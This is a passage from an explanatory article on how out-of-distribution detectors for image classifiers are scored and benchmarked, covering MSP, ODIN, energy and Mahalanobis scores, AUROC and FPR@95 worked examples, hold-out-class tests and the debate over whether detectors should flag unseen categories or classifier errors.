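# Out-of-Distribution Detection Benchmarks: What They Should Measure and Where They Go Wrong

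## Classifiers that meet unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input falls outside what a classifier learned from its training data. A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as handwritten digits into ten numerals. Inputs that belong to the categories and conditions of the training data are in-distribution (ID), and an OOD detector is an extra component that flags the others. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of ID and OOD test inputs with an agreed scoring method. Each benchmark sets its own definition of "outside", and that choice matters a great deal. Most published work is on images, so its findings may not carry over to text, speech or sensor readings.

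### Why a classifier always gives an answer

The last layer of a typical neural classifier produces one number per category, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing the results by their sum. The classifier then returns the category with the largest share, and it cannot return "none of these". If the training data held only cats, dogs and horses, the network splits 100% among those three categories even for a photograph of a toaster. This design assumes that test data comes from the same categories as the training set, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), calls the closed-world assumption.

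A classifier could also be trained on examples from outside its known categories. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) argued against this in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, because there are infinitely many possible outside examples, and a network that had to sort the known categories and also recognise everything else might need to be extremely large. Some later methods do train on a sample of outliers. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that this helps mainly when the outliers in the test resemble the ones in training.

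A classifier's forced answer to an unfamiliar input can do harm because it sometimes comes with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

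The usefulness of a flag depends on the application. In medicine, it can send a difficult case to a doctor. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the example of a website that identifies species from naturalists' photographs, where a possibly new species should prompt a request for expert help rather than a confident wrong name. The system can also abstain. A self-driving car cannot wait for an expert, so its flag has to trigger a safe action, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver. A false alarm briefly delays the naturalist but might have much worse consequences for the driver.

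### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has a scoring function and a threshold. The scoring function gives each input a number, with higher numbers meaning more familiar inputs, and the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold. Operators can set the threshold using ID data alone, by choosing a value that accepts a high share of it, such as 95%.

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline because they observed that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones, even when the probabilities are too high to trust. In the following example, a classifier for cats, dogs and horses is given three photographs. The logits are invented, and the other values are calculated from them.

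| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Log of the summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 | 5.07 |
| Toaster | 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.457, 0.338, 0.205 | 0.457 | 1.98 |
| Fox | 2, −1, −2 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 | 2.07 |

With a threshold of 0.7, MSP accepts the cat and flags the toaster. It also accepts the fox, which gets the same score as the cat. Each of the fox's logits is three lower than the corresponding logit for the cat, and softmax depends only on the differences between an input's logits, so the score doesn't reflect how weakly the fox activates every category.

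The last column retains that information. It is the energy score from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, the number that softmax divides by. (Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, so that higher still means more familiar.) A threshold of 3 would flag both the toaster and the fox. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus this score, which gives −0.07 for both the cat (5 − 5.07) and the fox (2 − 2.07). Since both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, the subtraction removes part of the signal. In their example with real images, a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten categories, and a house number from another dataset got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

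A distance-based detector uses the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits, rather than the logits themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector of each training category and score a new input by its distance to the nearest average. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies a lot. The score is the largest value, over categories *c*, of −(*f* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ_c), where *f* is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the category average and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all categories.

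ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, uses MSP as its score but makes two changes before computing it. It divides all logits by a large constant called the temperature, often 1,000, before softmax. It also shifts every pixel of the image slightly in whichever direction raises the top probability. This shift tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for OOD images, which makes their scores easier to separate.

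All four are post-hoc detectors, which anyone can apply to a trained classifier without retraining it. That convenience helps explain why so many post-hoc detectors exist and why researchers needed a way to rank them.

### One dataset against another

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection (2021)* credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the form of test introduced with it. Earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, but Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing public datasets.

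1. Train a classifier on one dataset, for instance the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
2. Take that dataset's own test images, which the classifier has not processed before, as the ID examples.
3. Take the images of some entirely different dataset as the OOD examples, resizing them where necessary. For CIFAR-10 they used SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and also pure noise.
4. Score every image in both groups and measure how well the scores separate them.

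Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution (ID) input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. With SUN as the OOD data, maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached 0.95 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 for one trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 categories. It reached 0.85 when the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and the OOD inputs were printed characters. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether the same score could pick out the classifier's own mistakes. This task is called failure detection, and it now has its own measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve.

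They did not mean the datasets to become fixtures. The paper calls it needless to tie later evaluations to its exact datasets and architectures, and asks for tests on a variety of tasks, with text as well as images. The field took up the image half. Liang and colleagues kept the procedure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and widened the list of outsiders: Tiny ImageNet (small pictures of 200 kinds of object), LSUN and iSUN (scenes), and two kinds of synthetic noise. They also reported the measure now known as FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. On CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN brought that share down from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%. (They had picked ODIN's settings separately for each outside dataset, using 1,000 of its images.)

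Lee and colleagues used the same format a year later, and Liu and colleagues used it in 2020 with six outside datasets. In 2019, Ahmed and Courville described tests of this kind as rapidly becoming the standard, but objected that a detector might only be learning to tell datasets apart.

### AUROC and FPR@95 on ten scores

Both measures are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a test has five ID images and five OOD images, and a detector gives the ID images scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.55 and the OOD images scores of 0.92, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35.

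To compute AUROC, we pair every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 25 pairs, and count the pairs in which the ID image scores higher.

| ID score | OOD scores below it | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | all five | 5 |
| 0.95 | all five | 5 |
| 0.93 | all five | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.45, 0.35 | 2 |

The total is 21, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. No threshold entered into it.

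FPR@95 does need a threshold. ID is the positive class, so a "true positive" is an ID image that the detector accepts and a "false positive" is an OOD image that it accepts. The threshold must be low enough for the detector to accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five ID images, it has to accept all five, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.55. At 0.55 the detector also accepts three of the five OOD images (0.92, 0.70 and 0.60), so FPR@95 is 60%. With 10,000 ID test images, the detector would need to accept 9,500 of them.

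Raising the lowest ID score from 0.55 to 0.75, with the other scores unchanged, increases AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92. It also cuts FPR@95 from 60% to 20%, because the threshold moves up to 0.75 and only one OOD image still passes. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few ID images that look least familiar to the detector, while AUROC averages over all ID images.

FPR@95 and AUROC can even rank two detectors in opposite orders. When Liu and colleagues tested their energy score on CIFAR-10 against a dataset of textures, it had a better FPR@95 than MSP (52.8% versus 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (0.852 versus 0.885).

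Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, whereas ODIN treats ID as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes FPR@95 to the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the original toy set, catching all five OOD images means flagging every image that scores up to 0.92, including two of the five ID images, so the same scores give an FPR@95 of 40% instead of 60%. Neither version of FPR@95 accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice, but average precision, a third common measure, does.

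### What "outside" can mean

A second dataset differs from the first in many ways at once, and it helps to distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces categories that were absent from training. For a classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses, a sharp, well-lit photograph of a fox is a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct category. The usual example is a blurry photograph of a dog, which Zhang and colleagues count as ID because its correct label is still "dog".

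The early tests counted some inputs as OOD even though they fit the model's categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one model to classify full-length amateur film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then treated snippets by professional critics as OOD, although those snippets are also favourable or unfavourable. In their speech experiments, they treated clear recordings with added traffic or restaurant noise as OOD too. A detector that flags such inputs does well on the test, but whether it would do well in use depends on whether anyone wants them flagged. Ahmed and Courville introduced the term semantic anomaly for inputs that differ in a factor that matters to the stated task, which in object recognition is usually the object's category.

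Semantic shifts also vary in size. Near-OOD inputs show unseen categories that resemble the known ones, as a wolf resembles the dogs in CIFAR-10, while far-OOD inputs, such as close-ups of house numbers, show categories that don't. Liang and colleagues found that ODIN improved on MSP much less when the unseen categories were close to the known ones. They trained a network on 80 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 categories and held out the other 20 as OOD inputs, so that both groups came from the same source. On cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN lowered the network's FPR@95 from 72.9% with MSP to 22.7%, but on the 20 held-out categories it lowered it only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

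### From single pairs to suites

Datasets of tiny pictures in ten or a hundred categories are far from most applications. *MOS (2021)*, by Huang and Li, kept the testing procedure used since 2016 but applied it at a larger scale, taking as its ID data ImageNet-1K, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. The OOD data came from four sources: plant photographs from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and from Places, and 5,640 images of textures. Because ImageNet has so many categories, overlap with the OOD data was a real risk, so Huang and Li selected the OOD classes by hand. From iNaturalist, for example, they chose 110 plant species that ImageNet lacks and sampled 10,000 pictures of them.

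Research groups chose their own out-of-distribution datasets for testing. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than a hundred papers and found no consistent pattern, so results from different papers can rarely be compared directly. To fix this, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put more than 30 methods into one codebase with a common benchmark. Version 1.5 followed in 2024 with 40 methods and four standard suites, two on CIFAR and two on ImageNet. Each suite sorts its out-of-distribution datasets into a near and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The OpenOOD team found similarity too difficult to judge across ImageNet's thousand varied categories, so they sorted those datasets by how hard they were to detect. "Near" in the ImageNet suites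 therefore means hard to detect, rather than similar to the training data as it does for CIFAR.

The four detectors described earlier fare as follows in the results of Zhang and colleagues, given as AUROC in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
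| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

MSP, the baseline that the other three methods were meant to replace, has the best score in both near-OOD columns, though it only narrowly beats energy. On far-OOD ImageNet data, it trails ODIN and energy by about four points. Lee and colleagues reported that the Mahalanobis detector outperformed ODIN in all their OOD tests, but on near-OOD ImageNet data it is barely better than chance. The data is not the only difference between these results, since the 2018 detector also combined several layers of the network and added a small perturbation to each image. But the multi-layer version, which OpenOOD lists separately, did even worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins across benchmarks, and they partly blame the inconsistent tests that researchers used when designing the methods.

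Someone choosing a detector for a clinic or a camera trap needs more than a table of benchmark scores. They have to decide what the detector should flag, since an unseen category, a blurred picture and an ordinary classifier error are different targets. They also need to know what the existing tests measure, which may not be the target they chose. If those tests fall short, they need to know what a better test would have to contain for its scores to be relevant to their deployment.

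## The view that detectors should find unseen categories

Ahmed and Courville argued in 2019 that a detector should flag inputs from categories that were absent from training. They based this on a more general claim, that "anomalous" has no definite meaning until somebody names a task. Their example is a photograph of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A system that sorts photographs by type of scene should treat it as an anomaly, because kitchens don't normally contain beds and the system has to judge the make-up of the room. For a system that names the main object in a photograph, the picture is not an anomaly, because it shows a bed and the system should recognise the bed despite the odd surroundings.

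### How a task decides what counts as an anomaly

Photographs differ in many ways at once, including the object, the background, the light, the camera and the file compression. Only some of these factors are relevant to a given task, meaning that the correct answer depends on them. The system should still answer correctly when an irrelevant factor changes, but flagging the input is useful when a relevant factor takes a value that never occurred in training, because the system may have no correct answer to give. Without a task, nobody can tell which changes matter, and one could justify flagging almost any input because every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way.

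*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) gives a practical example of an irrelevant change. An animal classifier trained only on daylight photographs has to recognise known species in night-time infrared images. A deer in infrared looks very different from the training images but is still a deer, and a detector that flagged every such image would make the system useless after dark.

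Ranking images by how unusual they look overall can even put them in the wrong order. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) gives an example in which the goal is to find pictures that don't contain a bird. If most of the normal pictures show birds against the sky, a bird on grass is statistically unusual because the background fills most of the frame. An airplane in the sky looks more like the normal pictures, but it is the one the system should flag.

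One objection is that a network trained on pictures of cows only on grass should be less confident about a cow on a beach. Ahmed and Courville reply that anyone who wants this is asking for a biased model, since the beach has no bearing on whether the animal is a cow. This is a good description of what a recogniser should be like, but it is less useful as advice to someone who already has an imperfect one. A network that relies on grass to identify cows is more likely to get the beach picture wrong, and its owner might want a warning.

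### Three uses and three assumptions

Ahmed and Courville motivate their view with three kinds of use. The first is the study of nature, and the website for naturalists is one example. Camera traps could also alert caretakers to an invasive species. Museums and herbaria have backlogs of unclassified specimens, and people often discover new species in these backlogs, so a program that helps sort them has to detect specimens that fit no known species.

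The second use is medicine. Chester, an online tool that reads chest X-rays, should recognise that a disease is new to it rather than assign it to a known subtype, and a program that identifies bacteria in a laboratory should detect a new strain. The third, which Ahmed and Courville themselves call contrived, is a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. That vehicle might move differently from the known kinds, so the car could make a dangerous decision if it mistook the vehicle for one of them.

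From these uses they draw three assumptions about what a test should look like:

1. The anomalies that matter in practice are semantic.
2. They are relatively rare, and finding them matters more than avoiding false alarms.
3. Nobody has examples of them beforehand.

Ahmed and Courville report average precision instead of AUROC because of the second assumption. The third rules out tuning on samples of the outside data, which Liang and colleagues had done with ODIN, so Ahmed and Courville ran ODIN with the same temperature and pixel shift throughout.

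### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommended a hold-out-class test instead of the standard comparison of whole datasets, on which even a crude model of pixel colours mostly did well. With CIFAR-10, the experimenter removes one category, such as airplanes, from the training data and trains a classifier on the other nine. The detector then scores all 10,000 test images, 1,000 of which are airplanes, and should give the airplanes the lowest scores. The experimenter repeats this for each of the ten categories and averages the results. All the images come from one collection, so the known and unseen categories share most of the quirks of how the pictures were gathered and processed.

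They ran the same test on STL-10, another dataset with ten categories of animals and vehicles. Telling a truck from a horse is far from what a biologist needs, so they also built five groups of similar categories from ImageNet: 12 breeds of hound, 10 kinds of car, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. Each category has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images. They chose from the twenty largest groups in ImageNet's hierarchy, preferring those closest to the intended uses. They left out beetles, which otherwise looked ideal, because some of the labels for leaf beetles and ladybugs seemed to overlap.

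Ahmed and Courville rejected two simpler designs. One is a single fixed split, in which the experimenter chooses some categories as unseen and keeps them for every test. Photos of the same category often share incidental features. Ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in someone's hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. If a fixed split puts ringneck snakes on the unseen side, a detector that reacts to hands gets a high score without recognising anything about snakes. Rotating the held-out category makes such accidents less likely to favour one method, but the hands are still there in the ringneck round, so they also ask for more careful collection of images. Later work, including *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), looks for leaks between the known and unseen sides of tests that split a dataset by class.

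The other rejected design treats one category as normal and all the rest as anomalies, for example by training a detector on dogs alone and testing whether it flags trucks, ships and frogs. This doesn't match the use of a classifier with many categories, or most real one-category problems, where the anomalies tend to be subtle variations of the same object. A factory that inspects one type of metal part is mainly looking for flaws like hairline cracks.

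Even with rotation, the tests match the stated assumptions only loosely. The anomalies are supposed to be rare, but they make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and a sixth of the spider and fungus sets. The tests also cover only half of the original argument, because they check whether a detector flags a new category but include no deliberate changes of lighting, style or camera that a good detector should ignore.

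### The results from 2019

The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over all hold-out rounds. A random detector scores the share of anomalies in the test set.

| Test | Random detector | MSP | ODIN | MSP with rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Hounds | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
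| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 44.2 |

These numbers are far below the near-perfect scores detectors were reaching on some dataset pairs at the time, and for snakes and spiders they are not much better than guessing. The scores behind these averages also vary widely by category. On CIFAR-10, MSP scored 49.1% when deer were the unseen category but only 14.1% for automobiles, perhaps because trucks were still among the training classes and the classifier mistook cars for them. In the car group, ODIN scored 9.5% on ambulances, slightly worse than a random detector.

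The last column comes from an idea for improving the classifier itself. Ahmed and Courville suspected that classifiers often get by on colour and texture. If the only furry animal in the training data is a cat, fur is enough to identify cats, and the network has no reason to treat another furry animal as new. To push the network towards shapes and parts, they gave it a second job during training, which was to predict which way someone had rotated an image. Telling whether a horse is upside down takes some information about legs and heads. The two jobs share the same network up to the last layer, and training minimises

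ℓ_combined = ℓ_classification + λ ℓ_rotation,

where λ sets the weight of the second job. They chose λ by classification accuracy alone, so no anomalies entered into the choice.

On CIFAR-10, this raised MSP's average precision from 34.9% to 40.2% and classification accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Average precision for unseen cats rose from 38.1% to 53.1%. On the five fine-grained groups, the gains were under two points, often about as large as the variation between the three training runs, so the evidence that rotation helps with similar species is weak. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from fairly small networks trained from scratch.

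In a second experiment, the researchers blanked out a 16-by-16-pixel square at a random position near the centre of each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 training image. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They warned that a training trick can improve test accuracy while the network learns less about what objects are.

The drop is too small to support that conclusion, because the masked networks varied by 0.7 points from run to run. The experiment does show that detection didn't improve with a small gain in accuracy. Later, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of classifying known categories correctly while rejecting unknown ones, and found that accuracy on known categories and detection of unseen ones are highly correlated. The rotation result fits that pattern too, though particular training methods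 could still be exceptions.

### A later test with moths

*Open-Insect* (2025) is a large benchmark for species monitoring. Chen, Lang and colleagues trained classifiers on moth photographs from three regions, with 2,497 known species in northeastern North America, 2,603 in western Europe and 636 in Central America. They tested 38 detection methods on three kinds of unknown. Moths recorded just outside a region's borders stood in for species that nobody has documented there yet, Australian moths for invasive species, and other insects and spiders for creatures outside the scope of the study.

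The nearest unknowns were the hardest to detect. In northeastern North America, MSP reached an AUROC of 86.7% on the neighbouring moths, 93.6% on the Australian moths and 94.3% on the other creatures. The energy score reached only 72.8% on the neighbouring moths. No method was best in every test, but MSP and its close variants remained among the best.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the detector was responding to the moth or to its surroundings. On a subset of the Central American images, MSP had an AUROC of 80.0%. Masking the insect lowered this to 46.6%, about the level of guessing, while masking the background lowered it only to 76.0%. This is good evidence against the worry about hands and race tracks, at least for this dataset.

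They also tested 197 images from an island in Panama, covering 133 species outside the known set, 59 of them probably new to science. Methods that did well on the neighbouring moths tended to do well on these images too. Described species therefore seem to be reasonable stand-ins for undescribed ones, although 197 images are too few to be sure.

The moth work casts doubt on the second and third assumptions as general rules. Light traps produce huge numbers of pictures and few taxonomists can verify a new species, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag less than 5% of images of known species. False alarms matter a great deal when each one takes up an expert's time. The assumption is more plausible in medicine, where missing a new disease may well be worse than making an unnecessary referral.

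The third assumption holds only in a narrow sense. Nobody has pictures of an undiscovered moth, but an expert can guess that it will look like other moths. When Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the Central American data with extra moth species as examples of the unknown, AUROC on the neighbouring species was 90.1%, compared with 85.3% when the examples were pictures of everyday objects. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses extra species to learn a separate boundary around each known species, and reports a mean AUROC of 98.4% on the Central American data.

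Models that match pictures to text are also biased towards known categories. *TerraIncognita* (2025), which tests such models on insects that may be new to science, attributes this bias to the limited list of names they choose from.

### Who decides which factors matter

In a classification task, the labels seem to settle which factors are relevant. Choosing the labels "cat, dog, horse" means deciding that species matters and colour doesn't. Outside classification there may be no labels, and people can disagree about which factors are relevant. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, point out that one operator may consider a person's age or gender relevant while another may not. They imagine a system that learns normal traffic from videos in which all taxi drivers happen to be women and all bus drivers men. A woman driving a bus lawfully would probably set off the alarm, even though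 the operator only wanted to catch traffic violations.

They propose letting operators name the factors a detector should ignore. Listing every relevant factor is typically impossible because anomalies are unexpected, but people often know in advance that gender or camera identity shouldn't count. Each training image gets a label for the factor to ignore, and training removes information about that factor from the network's features. The detector flags images whose remaining features are far from those of the normal images.

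Cohen and colleagues test this with familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. For example, they might remove left-facing pictures of one car model and right-facing pictures of another from the training data. At test time, the detector should accept these combinations but still flag an unknown car model. The hold-out-class test checks only whether the detector flags unknown classes.

Training labels also don't fully determine which categories are unseen. Suppose a classifier is trained only on the labels "dog" and "vehicle" and receives a picture of a cat. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) note in *ImageNet-OOD* that this classifier could equally well be an "animal" versus "vehicle" classifier, in which case the cat is an animal of a kind missing from the training pictures. The training data fits both readings. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Open-World Continual Learning*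 that whether to label a dog as a dog or by its breed is a subjective decision that depends on the application.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test set. They used a hierarchy of word meanings to find the broadest reading of each ImageNet category that still kept the categories apart, then excluded any candidate that fell under one of these readings. This rule would exclude the cat from a test for the dog-and-vehicle classifier. The test is cleaner as a result, but a deployed system will still receive images of cats, and its owner has to decide how the system should handle them.

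Circumstances can matter even when everyone agrees on the task. A moth that is an ordinary find in Australia is an anomaly in Quebec. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, argue that abnormality is always relative to the conditions in which an observation arose, and they use heart rate as an example. A high rate is normal during exercise but may signal an emergency at rest. If *x* is the observation and *c* the condition, most detectors learn only the overall distribution

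p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc,

which blends all conditions together.

Suppose, for example, that a patient exercises during 30% of the monitored time, and that their heart rate exceeds 140 in 20% of exercise readings and 0.1% of resting ones. Readings above 140 then make up 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 6%, of the total, so a detector that flags only the rarest 1% of readings would ignore them. A detector that used a motion sensor to tell that the patient was lying still would use the 0.1% rate instead and flag a reading above 140.

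Wilkinghoff and colleagues treat open-set recognition as a special case in which the known category serves as the condition. This supports the claim that anomalies depend on context, but it also means that naming the task may not be enough. For some systems, the designer must also specify where and when each input arises.

### Mixed categories and odd combinations

A test with held-out classes treats every input as belonging to either a known category or an unseen one. Ahmed and Courville give the liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, as an example that doesn't fit. If the training data contains only lions and tigers, they say, the classifier should split its probability evenly between the two. They left such cases out of their tests because suitable images are much harder to collect.

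Different detectors can give opposite results for a liger. Suppose a classifier for lions, tigers and leopards gives it logits of 5, 5 and 1 (invented numbers). The softmax probabilities are then 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so MSP is well below the threshold of 0.7 from the earlier example with cats and toasters, and the detector flags the animal. The energy score is the logarithm of *e*⁵ + *e*⁵ + *e*¹, which is 5.70. This is far above the earlier threshold of 3 and higher than the ordinary cat's score, so an energy detector accepts the liger as very familiar. Both results make some sense, because the animal strongly resembles two known categories but belongs to neither.

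The 50–50 answer isn't ideal either, because a blurry photograph of a lion could produce the same probabilities. A better photograph would resolve that case, but the liger needs a new label or an expert.

Other anomalies consist entirely of familiar things. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars whose autopilot disengaged behind a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. An object recogniser that identified the traffic lights was correct, and one that identified the stop signs was arguably correct too. The trouble came from how the objects related to the scene around them. When Elhafsi and colleagues reproduced situations like these in a driving simulator, the car stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection.

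They call these cases semantic anomalies, a different use of the term from the one for unseen categories. The cases still fit the original argument fairly well. If the task is driving, the relation between a traffic light and the truck underneath it is relevant, just as the bed is relevant in the kitchen. But they don't fit the hold-out-class test, because no object category is missing from training. A detector could pass every round of that test, and the car using it could still brake for billboards.

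Elhafsi and colleagues propose a separate monitor for this purpose. One program lists the objects in the camera image and briefly describes where they are, then a language model reasons about whether anything in the list could confuse the car. The monitor's judgements generally agreed with people's, but it was less useful for a robot arm whose learned controller failed in ways that nobody could explain.

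### New categories as material for learning

Most arguments for detecting unseen categories appeal to safety. The classifier is bound to be wrong about an input from an unseen category, so flagging the input prevents an error. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang et al.) notes that finding new categories is also useful for collecting data and for continual learning, in which a system keeps adding categories after its initial training.

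A museum searching for new moths wants a detector that flags unknown species. If the detector also flags known moths that the classifier has mislabelled, an expert has to separate the two. A detector that is good at spotting unseen species would be worth having even if it were poor at spotting ordinary classification mistakes.

Kim and colleagues give this defence a mathematical basis. They consider a system that learns groups of categories one after another and must then sort any input into the right category without being told which group it comes from. Suppose it first learns cats and dogs, and later horses and foxes. The probability that it assigns to "fox" for a new picture has two parts:

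P(fox | x) = P(second group | x) × P(fox | x, second group).

If the system gives the second group 0.8, and gives "fox" 0.9 within that group, the probability of "fox" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it mistakes the fox for something in the first group and gives the second group only 0.1, the probability of "fox" is at most 0.1, however well the system can tell foxes from horses. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct category's probability, so it is the sum of the losses for the two parts and is low only when both are low.

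Choosing the group amounts to OOD detection. A model of the cats-and-dogs group, for example, has to recognise that a fox doesn't belong to it. Kim and colleagues prove that good detection for each group and good classification within each group are together necessary and sufficient for good performance on the whole task. Their basic theorem covers categories that the system has already learned, group by group, and they extend it to systems that must also detect unlearned categories.

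Detection is only the first step towards learning something new. Kim and colleagues assume that labelled training data for each new group is already available, because a system generally can't name new categories or check its detections without human help. Wrongly flagged inputs would also carry over into the next round of training. *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (2024) adds that labelling every new sample is too expensive to be practical, so the system has to select which flagged inputs a person should label.

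## The view that detectors should find the classifier's own errors

A doctor who relies on a program to read chest X-rays mostly wants to know when the program is wrong. An unfamiliar disease can cause errors, but so can a poor exposure, a scanner at another hospital or an ordinary hard case, and the harm to the patient may be the same. On this view, a detector should flag all of the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for it.

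Proponents of this view argue that experiments on OOD detectors often don't test what researchers say the detectors are for. Many papers on OOD detection open by warning about silent failures, where a classifier gives a wrong answer with no sign that anything is amiss, and offer a method for catching them. But their experiments give each test image an "outlier" label, which records whether it came from the ID dataset or another one, and score the detector on how well it recovers that label. The score doesn't depend on whether the classifier answered correctly. Jaeger and colleagues cite the original papers on ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector as examples.

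### Apes, bears and the outlier label

Their example is a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. Its test images include two apes of breeds absent from the training data, a meerkat and a house number. If the classifier calls one of the unfamiliar apes an ape, it is right, and a warning would help nobody. But if the benchmark's designer has counted new breeds as out-of-distribution, a detector scores better for flagging the picture than for accepting it.

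If the designer counts new breeds as "inside", the scoring goes wrong in the other direction. The classifier might call the unfamiliar ape a bear, and a detector that flagged the picture would lose points even though it had caught a mistake. The table lists the cases.

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Should the detector flag it? (outlier label) | Should the detector flag it? (error label) |
|---|---|---|---|
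| Ape of a known breed | Ape | No | No |
| Ape of a known breed | Bear | No | Yes |
| Ape of an unseen breed | Ape | Up to the designer | No |
| Ape of an unseen breed | Bear | Up to the designer | Yes |
| Meerkat or house number | Ape or bear | Yes | Yes |

Changes of lighting raise the same difficulty. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured a network's accuracy at each step. It fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't obvious whether a test should count the images at the first step as OOD, since the network still classifies most of them correctly. Error labels avoid this decision because they depend only on whether the network classifies each image correctly.

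### Three pitfalls and what follows from them

Jaeger and colleagues describe three pitfalls in the way researchers test detectors, and derive a requirement from each.

One pitfall is that four research fields work on the same problem with different tests and measures. The fields are OOD detection; misclassification detection, which looks for errors on ordinary test images; selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer; and predictive uncertainty quantification, which tries to attach meaningful probabilities to a model's outputs. Some of the measures exclude competing methods by design. For instance, the uncertainty field uses measures that only work on class probabilities, so it can't evaluate a distance such as the Mahalanobis score.

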